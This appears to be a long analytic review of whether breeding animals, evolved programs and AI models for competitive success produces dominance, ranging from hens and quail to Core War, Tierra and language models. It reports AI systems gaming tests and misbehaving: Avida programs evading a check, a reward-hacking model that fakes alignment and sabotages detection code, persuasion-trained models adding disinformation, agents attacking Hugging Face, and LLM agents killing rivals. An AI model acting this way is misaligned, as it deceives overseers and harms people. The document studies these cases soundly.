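When each hen lived alone, the commercial strain laid the most eggs, followed by Muir's hens and then the unselected line. In cages of 12, Muir's hens laid the most, and 20% of them had died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 54% of the unselected hens and 89% of the commercial ones.

The usual lesson drawn from hen breeding is that selecting the most productive hens produces bullies. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which applies the lesson to how scientists are rewarded, says that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest, so selecting them can lower the total number of eggs. The logic is sound. Suppose a gene adds 10 eggs to a hen's own output but reduces the output of each of her eight cagemates by 3. A breeder who picks the best layer will favour the gene, but once every hen has it, each gains 10 eggs from her own copy and loses 24 because of her cagemates,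 a net loss of 14.

The commercial strain isn't quite a test of this, because its breeders scored hens that lived alone, so no hen could have laid more by pecking a rival. If selection caused the higher death rate, as the 2014 review concludes, it did so as a side effect, because some genes that raised a hen's own output also made her more harmful to others. Programs scored in isolation could likewise turn out to harm each other when a designer puts them together. But the strain had a separate history for two decades, and something else in that history may have contributed to the higher death rate.

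*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a more direct test, in which Japanese quail could reach food only once a day and had limited access to the feeder. Researchers selected birds in one line by the estimated effect of each bird's genes on its own weight. After 23 rounds of selection for this measure of individual success, the birds were no heavier and more of them were dying. In a second line, the researchers also counted the effect of each bird's genes on its cagemates, and those birds did gain weight.

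Breeders can avoid some of this harm without measuring it. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (2013), Muir, Bijma and Schinckel selected quail for weight and survival, housing some with relatives and others with random companions. Weight rose ten times as fast among the birds housed with relatives, and 6.6% of them died, compared with 8.5% of the others. Relatives share many genes, so a bird with genes that harm its cagemates will tend to suffer from the same genes in them. A breeder of programs could do the same by testing each program against copies of itself, so that its aggression harms it too.

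The pecking may not have had anything to do with dominance. Ian Duncan of the University of Guelph told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, that it was less a matter of aggression than "a feeding mechanism gone wrong", in which caged hens mistake each other for food. If so, Muir bred out a very harmful behaviour that involved no wish to control other hens. Plants can compete harmfully too. The review of social genetic effects that describes Muir's cages mentions an experiment on the small plant *Arabidopsis* in which selecting whole groups changed leaf area but selecting individuals didn't, probably because plants that do well individually hold back their neighbours.

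### Circuits that were already there

All the animals in these experiments started with a nervous system that could produce fear and aggression. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* argues that the foxes changed so fast in the first ten generations because selection was acting on genetic variation already present in the founders. A few foxes in Belyaev's first generation were already fairly calm around people, so he didn't have to wait for mutations to produce friendly ones. The founders weren't completely wild, since farmers had bred their ancestors in captivity for about 50 years. Some of the physical changes often credited to Belyaev's selection had appeared before his experiment began.

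Selection strengthened or weakened responses the animals already had. *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* found 28 genes that differed in activity between the brains of tame and aggressive rats after more than 60 generations of selection. The finding doesn't show how many of these genes cause the difference in behaviour, but neither line had to evolve a new way of fighting. Old responses can also be hard to remove. *The Selfish Machine* points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still struggle when distressed, even after thousands of years of breeding for docility.

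A program bred from random strings starts with no circuits for aggression, so mutation and selection would have to build them before selection could strengthen them. The speed of change in Muir's hens is therefore a poor guide to how long aggression would take to evolve in such a program, or whether it would evolve at all.

Animal experiments may also mislead us about how much selecting a program for one behaviour changes its others. A stress hormone acts on much of the body, so selecting foxes for calmness around people can change how they respond to being caught. If a program is a lookup table with one bit for each kind of encounter, selecting it for standing firm at a doorway needn't change what it does at food. A neural network is somewhere between the two, because the same connections can affect its behaviour in many situations. The animal experiments are probably most informative about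 programs bred from a network that can already fight.

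## What evolved programs and robots did

Aggressive behaviour can evolve from scratch. Most of the programs that researchers have bred in contests began as random code or random connection weights, and in some experiments aggression evolved in fewer than 100 generations.

### Creatures that fought over a cube

One of the closest things on record to a genetic algorithm that rewards dominance is a 1994 experiment in which the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to compete for a cube. Two creatures started on opposite sides of the cube and had eight seconds to take control of it. Each creature's genes specified its body of jointed blocks and the network of simple units that drove its muscles. Floreano and Keller (2010) call the study pioneering in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a review of similar work with robots.

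If d₁ and d₂ are the creatures' final distances from the cube, the first creature's fitness is:

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

A creature that ends up 1 unit from the cube, with its rival 3 units away, scores 1.5 and the rival scores 0.5. If it pushes the rival back to 9 units, it scores 1.8 without getting any closer. The two scores always add to 2, so one creature can gain only what the other loses. When both touch the cube, the one that surrounds it more wins.

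Sims typically bred 300 creatures at a time and kept the top fifth of each generation, and a run could last 100 generations. In most runs he bred two species separately, and each creature competed only against the previous generation's best member of the other species. The two opponents weren't competing for the same places in the next generation, so holding the opponent back helped a creature only because Sims's formula counted the opponent's distance.

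Some species took many generations to reach the cube, while others had a fairly good strategy within 10 or 20. When both species could reach it, they evolved ways to stop each other. Some creatures pushed their opponent away, and others covered the cube with their bodies. One large creature nudged the cube aside and pinned its smaller opponent down. This is the strongest kind of dominance a designer might score, because it restricts what a rival can do.

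But most of the creatures behaved in much the same way whatever their opponent did. Sims had given them sensors for both the cube and the opponent, though only a few used them to adjust their behavior, such as an arm-like creature that followed the cube when it moved. A crab-like creature that had evolved to walk forward kept walking past the cube and over its opponent.

Sims also matched the best creatures from separate runs against each other, so they met opponents unlike those they had evolved against. The overall winner batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. Although the score rewarded keeping the rival away from the cube, grabbing the cube quickly worked better than holding the rival down.

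### Robots that hunted other robots

Floreano and Keller describe a contest between two kinds of small wheeled robot, predators and prey. A predator's fitness was higher the sooner it touched its prey, and a prey robot's was higher the longer it avoided being touched. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predator but could detect it only within half a centimetre, while the predator could see the prey from up to a metre away.

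The researchers bred 80 predators and 80 prey in ten simulated runs of 100 generations and three runs of 25 generations with real robots. Each robot faced the best opponents from the previous five generations. At first most robots turned on the spot. The prey then evolved to drive fast, and the predators evolved to track them and cut them off. Later the prey raced along the walls, and the predators evolved to back against a wall and wait for them. No strategy lasted, because selection favoured opponents that could beat it.

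At one stage the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They nearly always caught the prey before they would have hit a wall, so avoiding walls no longer affected their scores. A motive that stopped affecting who won could presumably disappear in the same way.

### Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which run in the memory of the same simulated computer, and the last one running wins. The memory holds code and data in the same cells, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent. The opponent stops running if it then reaches an instruction that ends its process. Some warriors scatter such instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for their opponent before attacking.

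People have bred warriors since at least 1991, but have mostly succeeded only in small memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) bred them in a full-sized memory of 8,000 cells by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the variants. The model received a manual for the game's programming language, some example warriors and an instruction to improve the current warrior. Like Belyaev's foxes, the first warriors therefore drew on ready-made behaviour, in this case attack code that people had written.

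The score, which Kumar and colleagues say accounts for "both survival and dominance", divides a fixed amount of fitness at each moment among the warriors still alive, so a warrior gets more for killing an opponent earlier. In a fight between two warriors, each gets 1 if both survive to the end. If one kills the other a quarter of the way through, the killer gets 1.75 (0.25 for the first quarter and 1.5 for the rest) and the victim gets 0.25.

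In a battle of five warriors, one death raises each survivor's share from 1 to 1.25 for the remaining time, so the killer gains no more than the bystanders. That would weaken selection for killing if all five were evolving against each other, but in this experiment the opponents were fixed, so only the new warrior's score mattered.

The algorithm sorted warriors into a grid by how many processes they launched and how much of the memory they used, and kept the best one in each cell. A weak warrior of an unusual type could therefore survive and later give rise to a better one. When the researchers removed the grid and made all the warriors compete for one place, the results were much worse.

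The first experiment ran 1,000 steps of variation and selection against each of 294 warriors written by people. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1%, but a typical one beat or tied only 27.9%, so most were specialists against the opponent they had evolved to fight.

The second experiment made each new warrior fight the champions of earlier rounds, in 96 runs. Over the rounds, the champions did better against 317 human-written warriors they hadn't evolved against. One champion beat 80% of them. When each new warrior faced a long history of champions instead of only the latest, there were 77% fewer cases in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

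Skill at eliminating rivals can therefore carry over to unfamiliar rivals if the breeder keeps changing the opposition. It could not carry over to anything outside Core War, because the warriors consist of instructions for a machine that exists only inside the game. Aggression was also only part of what made them successful. Selecting for dominance also produced warriors that were hard to kill, since the best scorers tended to launch a great many processes, all of which an opponent has to stop.

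Champions from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, though the effect was weak and appeared only across many runs. Their code did not become more alike. This fits the argument that selection acts on a program's behavior and leaves open how the code produces it, but the researchers measured similarity by processing the code as text, which might register superficial differences. A simple statistical model could predict about 46% of the variation in the warriors' success from their code. Such predictions might let a breeder run fewer matches, but they don't measure the warriors' motives.

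A warrior starts with at most 100 instructions, and it would be odd to say that it wants anything. The language model that wrote the warriors is far more complex, but the experiment didn't breed it, and the warriors' victories didn't change it. The same was presumably true in earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues, in which Dharna and colleagues (2025) had language models write competing players for a game of pursuit and evasion.

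### Winning by crashing the opponent

A program scored only on wins may evolve to stop its opponent from playing at all. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who evolve programs, describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students entered programs in a contest of five-in-a-row, a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network.

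The network received the board position and returned the coordinates of its move. Its coordinate encoding allowed moves to extremely distant squares, and networks that immediately made such a move won many games. The opposing programs expanded their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

The network only named a large number and had no information about its opponents' memory, though a person who did this on purpose would be a saboteur. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many networks competed or for how many generations, and the trick would have failed against any program that stored only the occupied squares. But it crashed real software outside the game, whereas Kumar's warriors could crash only other warriors inside a simulated machine, where that is the object of the game. With such simple programs, harm to opponents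 that the breeder never considered is a more realistic worry than a will to dominate.

Another program bred for a high score in the video game Q\*bert evolved a kind of suicide attack. It lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collected the points for the kill. Because of a bug, the game didn't count this as a lost life, so the program could repeat the trick indefinitely. Like Pinker's bee, it had no general tendency to preserve itself, but dying this way also carried no penalty.

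Sabotage doesn't always give a program an advantage over its rivals. In a system for repairing faulty software, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the flawed scoring rule then gave every candidate perfect marks. This was a serious problem for the breeder, but the candidate that deleted the files was no more likely than its rivals to be copied. If only that candidate had received perfect marks, its descendants could quickly have taken over.

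### Players and robots that earned points

Axelrod's 1987 experiment scored players by their average points against eight strategies that people had written, not by whether they beat their opponents. He bred 20 players at a time for 50 generations and repeated this 40 times. Most of the winners behaved much like TIT FOR TAT. Some exploited one of the eight strategies and earned more than TIT FOR TAT would have, even though they lost points against some of the others as a result.

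He also bred players against each other. At first cooperation declined, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with opponents that choose their moves more or less at random. After 10 or 20 generations, players that returned cooperation and punished defection began to spread, because they scored well, mostly by cooperating with each other. The mix of opponents had changed while the game and the scoring stayed the same, so a breeder who stopped early would have reached the wrong conclusion about what the scoring favoured.

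Floreano and Keller describe a test of cooperation with robots the size of a sugar cube. The robots worked in groups of ten and pushed tokens towards a white wall. A robot could push a small token alone, which earned it 1 point. A large token needed at least two robots and gave 1 point to every robot in the group, including those that hadn't helped. Two robots could therefore earn the group 10 points by pushing a large token together, or 2 by pushing one small token each.

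The population consisted of 100 such groups. When the arena contained only large tokens, cooperation evolved in all 20 repetitions. When it contained both large and small tokens, groups of unrelated robots always came to specialise in the small ones, which were easier to move and earned the robot that pushed them just as much. Groups of clones mostly pushed the large ones, even though each robot did worse individually by doing so. All ten robots in a clone group carried the same genes, so the genes that spread were those that earned the most for the whole group.

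Shared information, like shared genes, can create a common interest. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots which learn by passing information to each other can give up some of their own chances of survival to help the robots they share it with.

In a second series of experiments at Lausanne, robots with blue lights were placed in an arena where food and poison looked the same except from very close by. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* points out that the setup didn't especially encourage communication, yet swarms that could see each other's lights did significantly better. Robots in groups of relatives evolved to signal where the food was, although this brought more competitors to it. Floreano and Keller report that signalling that put the signaller at a disadvantage never evolved among unrelated robots when selection acted on individuals. Lehman and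 colleagues report that in some of these groups, robots evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competitors then evolved to light up at the poison.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, studied how robots come to hide information. In the first few generations, the robots became good at finding food while flashing their lights at random. But robots that found food stayed near it, so the arena was brightest there and others could find the food by heading for the light. Since the robots were competing, selection quickly favoured those that revealed less about where the food was.

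The robots never became completely secretive. After about 500 generations, around 60% of them never lit up near food and around 10% did so most of the time, according to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. A third were strongly attracted to blue light and another third avoided it. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the lights revealed less, a robot lost less by leaving its own on, so the pressure to conceal weakened.

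Lehman and colleagues add that some robots in competitive groups still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them. The robots were scored on finding food and avoiding poison, and nobody scored secrecy or deception in any of these experiments. Misleading a competitor helped because the food was limited, which is also why shutting the gate helped in the crowded arena.

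### Worlds without a score

Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built in 1990, is the classic example of the ecosystem scenario. Its programs copied their own code into a shared memory, and unreliable copying kept introducing mutations. When the memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs and those that had made the most errors. Ray expected to spend years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but according to Lehman and colleagues, complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing.

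The first parasites had lost the instructions for copying themselves and ran a neighbour's copying code instead. A shorter program takes less time to copy, so a parasite half as long as its host could reproduce about twice as often with the same processing time. But parasites couldn't replace their hosts altogether, because they needed their hosts' code. Some hosts then evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved ways round it.

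Other programs, called hyper-parasites, captured a parasite's processor and used it to copy themselves. This is perhaps the purest case of control over others in any of these experiments, since one program took over the means by which another acts. The control served only to get the hyper-parasite copied, and it required just a few lines of machine code. Groups of identical programs also evolved to cooperate by running parts of each other's code, until cheaters evolved that took processing time from them.

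Turchin and Burtsev (2006), in *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, gave their simulated agents a few senses, a set of elementary actions and a small neural network to connect them, but no strategies. The agents evolved the hawk and dove strategies from Maynard Smith's theory, as well as a third called bourgeois, in which an animal fights for what it already holds and gives way when it is the intruder. Bourgeois is closer than pure aggression to what biologists mean by dominance, since one side yields in every encounter.

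The simulations produced two strategies that the theory hadn't included, in which agents attacked or defended as a group. These strategies could evolve only if agents could perceive inherited markers on each other, which let them tell allies from strangers. The markers therefore made both cooperation and organised aggression possible. This supports Hendrycks's warning that kindness within a group can go with ruthlessness towards outsiders, though some agents in the same simulations avoided fighting altogether.

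Experimenters can also add a rule to such a world and see how the programs evolve in response. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, was studying harmful mutations in Avida, a later system of self-copying programs, and wanted to stop the programs from reproducing any faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The reproduction rate stayed the same for a while and then began to rise.

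Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed as harmless. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. The programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and the same chance of reproducing faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking each lineage's rate of reproduction in the main environment.

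This is a small working example of what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear from partial control. It also suggests that a simple program can cheat on a test without recognising it as one. Ofria's programs only had to respond differently to some feature of the test, and the ones that didn't were deleted. A breeder who tested programs for dominance and deleted those that failed could get the same result, unless the test closely resembled normal life or the breeder kept watching afterwards.

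### How simple the winners were

The robots that pushed tokens and signalled to each other had fewer than 15 neurons each, and Axelrod's players were 70-bit lookup tables. Explaining their behaviour doesn't require a goal, let alone a lasting motive to control others. Sims's creatures had larger networks, but those that ignored their opponents are very unlikely to have wanted to dominate them.

*After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, notes that machines as simple as the Lausanne robots can deceive each other. It argues that researchers who compare minds should therefore ask how complex an animal's deception is and how far it extends to new contexts, not just whether the animal deceives. The same standard makes sense for dominance. A robot shoving its rivals in one arena is very weak evidence of a motive to dominate, but a robot that found new ways to control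 them in unfamiliar surroundings would be much harder to explain without one.

Evolved robot controllers usually perform much worse outside the environment where they evolved, because they come to rely on its peculiarities. Floreano and Keller call this a major issue in their field. Lehman and colleagues mention an evolved electronic circuit that worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing each robot in several environments during evolution or by adding noise to the simulation. If they were selecting for dominance, the same measures could cause aggression that evolved in one environment to carry over to others.

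One of Floreano and Keller's experiments shows that even a robot with a small network can seek something as a means to an end. The researchers bred 100 robots for 200 generations and scored them for moving fast and keeping away from walls. A robot's simulated battery lasted for only a third of the trial. It could recharge in one corner, but it scored almost nothing there because the walls were so close. The best robots explored the arena until they had about 10% of their charge left, drove to the corner, turned round and left. Their networks had evolved an internal representation of the arena, which let them combine their location with their remaining charge.

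The robots kept themselves charged because a robot with a flat battery stopped earning points, although nobody had rewarded charging itself. This is a small-scale example of Russell's argument about the coffee robot. They also recharged only as much as helped their score, whereas a robot with a built-in preference for the charger would have stayed there longer. Recharging raised the score at some moments and lowered it at others, so selection could favour robots that did it only when it helped.

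None of these contests seems to have produced a comparable result for control over rivals, because controlling a rival was an advantage in nearly every match that Sims or Kumar and colleagues ran. An obvious next step would have been to put Sims's creatures in an arena with an opponent and no cube. Researchers would still have had to interpret the results carefully, since the crab would probably have walked over its opponent again just by walking forward.

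## What competitive training did to neural networks and language models

Large language models have billions of adjustable weights, far more than any of the evolved robots, and most researchers used to think that evolution couldn't search so many at once. In 2025 two groups found ways to do it. Their work shows that people could breed large models for dominance, but it doesn't show what would happen if they did, because both groups scored their models on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic.

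### How people breed large models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a trained language model and added small random changes to every weight in each copy. They then tested the copies on combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

A genetic algorithm would now copy the best scorers. Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy, which blends all the changes into one new model:

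θ_new = θ_old + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

Here θ is the list of weights, εₙ is the random change to copy n, N is the number of copies and α sets the size of the step. Zₙ is how far copy n scored above or below the average, in standard deviations. Suppose one weight is 0.1 higher in the first of two copies and 0.1 lower in the second. If the first copy scores better, Z is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, so both terms push the weight up, towards the winner's value and away from the loser's.

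The method raised the accuracy of one small model from 10.0% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement learning method they tried reached 32.5%.

A copy doing arithmetic can't affect another copy. If a designer made the copies fight, their scores would become relative, because Z depends on the average. But with 30 copies, an attack that took 1 point from the attacker and 3 from one rival would still lower the attacker's standing, as it would in the large populations of the spite calculation.

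Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used populations of more than a million. They did this by reducing the memory needed to store the random changes. A block of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but multiplying one column of 4,000 random numbers by one row of 4,000 produces a change to the whole block, so only 8,000 numbers need to be stored. They scored models on reasoning problems and on predicting text, and evolved one language model from scratch.

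They also proved that as models grow, the update approaches the one ordinary training would make, provided the random changes shrink fast enough. So knowing that a large model "evolved" in this way gives little reason to expect different motives from those ordinary training on the same score would produce.

Other systems leave the language model unchanged and breed the programs it writes. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose changes to a program, automated evaluators score the results, and a database selects the programs the models will work from next. One of these programs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of the company's infrastructure. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, which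 serves as the fitness function, and Google Cloud lets customers define their own. A customer could presumably write one that makes programs fight, but the uses Google DeepMind lists are problems such as routing lorries and speeding up calculations.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Boudry and his critics disagreed about, evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code that supplies its instructions and tools. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran 80 rounds in which agents rewrote their own code, and the best agent's score on one set of programming problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights stayed fixed. When the researchers swapped in a different model, the evolved code raised that model's score from 19% to 59.5%.

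An agent was more likely to become a parent if it scored well, but less likely if it already had many working children. The second rule makes it harder for one lineage to take over. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but warned that if the tests left out something important, such as safety, the process could make agents worse in that respect over successive generations.

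Later systems changed what the score measures and what the agents can edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It scores an agent by combining the performance of all the agent's descendants (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026). This score is closer to biological fitness, but the descendants still earn their scores by doing tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents also rewrite the procedure that produces new agents.

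| Method | What earns a high score | What the next generation inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Solving reasoning problems or predicting text | A blend of changes to the model's weights |
| AlphaEvolve | Whatever the user's evaluator measures | The program's code |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Solving programming problems | The agent's code, but not new model weights |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Having descendants that perform well | The agent's code |
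| Hyperagents | Coding, reviewing papers, designing robot rewards or grading mathematics | The agent's code, including the part that writes new versions |

In the main experiments with hyperagents, people still set a fixed rule for choosing parents. The researchers also reported preliminary attempts to let the system improve that rule. An agent that could rewrite the rule to favor its own lineage would take over part of the breeder's job, which is the kind of change Müller, Steels and Szathmáry worry about.

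Where a will to dominate could arise also depends on what the next generation inherits. If the language model's weights are fixed, breeding can't give the model a new motive, but it can change the model's instructions. A breeder who rewarded dominance might get code containing the instruction "Shut the other agents out before doing anything else". The model might follow that instruction but be harmless without it. Such an instruction would be much easier to find than a motive spread across billions of weights. Evolution strategies change the weights themselves, so a breeder using these methods would lose that advantage.

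### Agents that learned by competing

More evidence about competition comes from reinforcement learning. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two agents to collect apples in a game called Gathering. Each could fire a beam, and an agent that took two hits disappeared from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward, but it let the shooter collect apples without competition while the other agent was gone.

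The agents fired more when apples were scarce. Removing a rival took time, so it helped an agent only when both were competing for the same apples, as with the gate in the crowded arena.

Larger neural networks learned to fire more often in Gathering. But in a second game, where two wolves got more reward for catching their prey together, larger networks cooperated more. So the more capable agents were better at learning whatever behavior was rewarded. This fits both Pinker's view that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals and Russell's view that control can be useful for reaching a harmless goal.

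The beam experiment mainly compared agents that had learned under different conditions, so it can't show whether an agent fires because it expects more apples or because it has picked up the habit of firing at anything nearby.

Competition can also teach agents subtler ways of controlling rivals. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if they were all out of sight and lost one if the seekers could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

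Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The seekers next learned to stand on a box and ride it to a shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

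These hiders restricted what their rivals could do, as Cat did when she locked the only door. But the reward made this useful, because a seeker with a ramp was likely to find them. Baker and colleagues also tried the trained agents on five other tasks, such as counting objects and building a shelter, to see which skills carried over. To find out whether the hiders wanted to restrict seekers, a tester could have stopped rewarding them for staying hidden, let them learn the new rules, and watched whether they kept locking the ramps.

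Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) came closest to producing what biologists call dominance. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they trained agents in contests modelled on the hawk-dove game, in which the agents could learn whom they were facing. The agents formed stable relationships in which one tended to attack and the other to yield, much like Schjelderup-Ebbe's chickens, even though nobody had programmed a hierarchy or rewarded rank. They also passed their hierarchy on to new agents.

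A hierarchy can therefore form even if none of its members has a will to dominate. Two agents can follow the same rule, attacking rivals they expect to yield and yielding to rivals they expect to attack, and still end up with different ranks.

### Language models that competed for an audience

In El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, the contests were over customers, voters and readers.

The researchers trained two small language models, one from the Qwen family and one from Llama. Each model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and a simulated audience of 20 people, played by a third language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the winning pitch and discarded the other. They did the same with statements for election candidates and social media posts about news articles. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what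 the audience would think of each message.

After training, they measured how often each model's messages beat those of its untrained version. They also had GPT-4o look for false or harmful content. These are the results for models that also learned from the audience's thoughts:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
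| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. In nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, the problem became more common. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter.

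Some of the increases are small in absolute terms. In sales, each model wrote only three or four more misleading pitches per thousand. The paper's abstract can also mislead, because it pairs gains and harms that sometimes came from different models or training methods. For instance, it sets Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. So training on a simulated audience made the model more persuasive to humans, but the comparison doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

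Qwen's sales results give reason to doubt that lying was the way to win. With the simpler training method, its misleading pitches became 57% more common, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the increase in misleading pitches might come from training a model on its own writing, whichever pitches the audience picks. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help check this, for the same reason that the mouse breeders needed an unselected line.

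The false claims also harmed the audience more than the rival. A pitch can't lock out a competitor or make it yield, so the models had little opportunity to dominate. The results do support Hendrycks's claim that competitive pressure can favour systems that break rules, since El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. But the effect wasn't uniform, because one model became more accurate in one market while winning more readers.

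### Cheating that spread to other tasks

A model can also learn to win by exploiting flaws in the program that scores it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheating worked. One trick made the test program stop early and report success.

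As the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded. It cooperated with fictional criminals, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

The researchers then changed the model's training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't have determined how the model behaved elsewhere. Plausibly, cheating against instructions teaches a model to act like the sort of character who does that, while cheating with permission does not.

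This suggests that rewarding a language model for dominance could have very different effects depending on how the breeder described the contest. A model told that it was playing a game might learn only to play hard, while one told that it was hurting unwilling victims might become dangerous in other situations. Nobody seems to have tested this with dominance. The model in Anthropic's experiment had also already learned a great deal about how cheaters behave.

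Scoring can also lead to harm outside the laboratory. During an evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This finding gives no evidence that they wanted to dominate.

### Survival without a score

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated world without training them to compete there. Each agent used energy as it moved and died when it ran out. It could collect energy, share it, spend it to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell the agents to survive.

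In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent could roughly double the survivor's remaining time. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in half. Two GPT-4.1 models, GPT-4o-mini and two Claude models never attacked, and one of the Claude models usually shared its energy.

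Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. The percentages and the spread of the results are consistent with six trials in each condition, which would mean five attacks without the sentence and one with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time. With the same sentence, one of the Gemini models stopped attacking, and the other still attacked in half the trials.

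Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change suggests that its aggression came from a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the sentence might also have changed the kind of story the model was continuing. An agent that cared about surviving might reasonably relax on hearing that it was only in a game, and so might one acting out a survival drama, so the result is hard to interpret.

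The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond an area of poison, which they said would soon kill anyone who entered. GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial with a safe path but in only a third of the trials with poison. GPT-4.1-mini did the same, although it had never attacked anyone. One of the Gemini models attacked in half the energy trials but always walked into the poison. Both patterns are hard to explain by a single survival instinct that was stronger in some models than in others.

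Turning back may not have shown a preference for survival over the task. The models that always entered the poison got only about half as far on average as they did on the safe path, which suggests that many died before reaching the treasure. Even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have had little reason to enter the poison if it expected to die on the way.

Attacks in a world with plenty of food would be better evidence of a drive to control others. In longer simulations with regrowing food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. These attacks are more suggestive than the test with no food, but with so many agents, some attackers may still have been short of energy.

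### How far imitation explains the results

Language models learn from human writing, which includes war stories, advertisements, political speeches and accounts of people fighting over food. Byrnes and Boudry would probably object that when a model attacks or lies, it is imitating what people do in such situations.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models in their experiment picked up survival strategies from human text, which evolution had shaped indirectly by shaping the people who wrote it. They leave open whether the models have formed real goals or are matching patterns. The instructions they gave the agents also encouraged imitation by using the words "die" and "kill", listing each agent's parent and descendants, and asking agents to describe their "thoughts and feelings". An agent that apologised to its victim before attacking was acting as a character in a story might.

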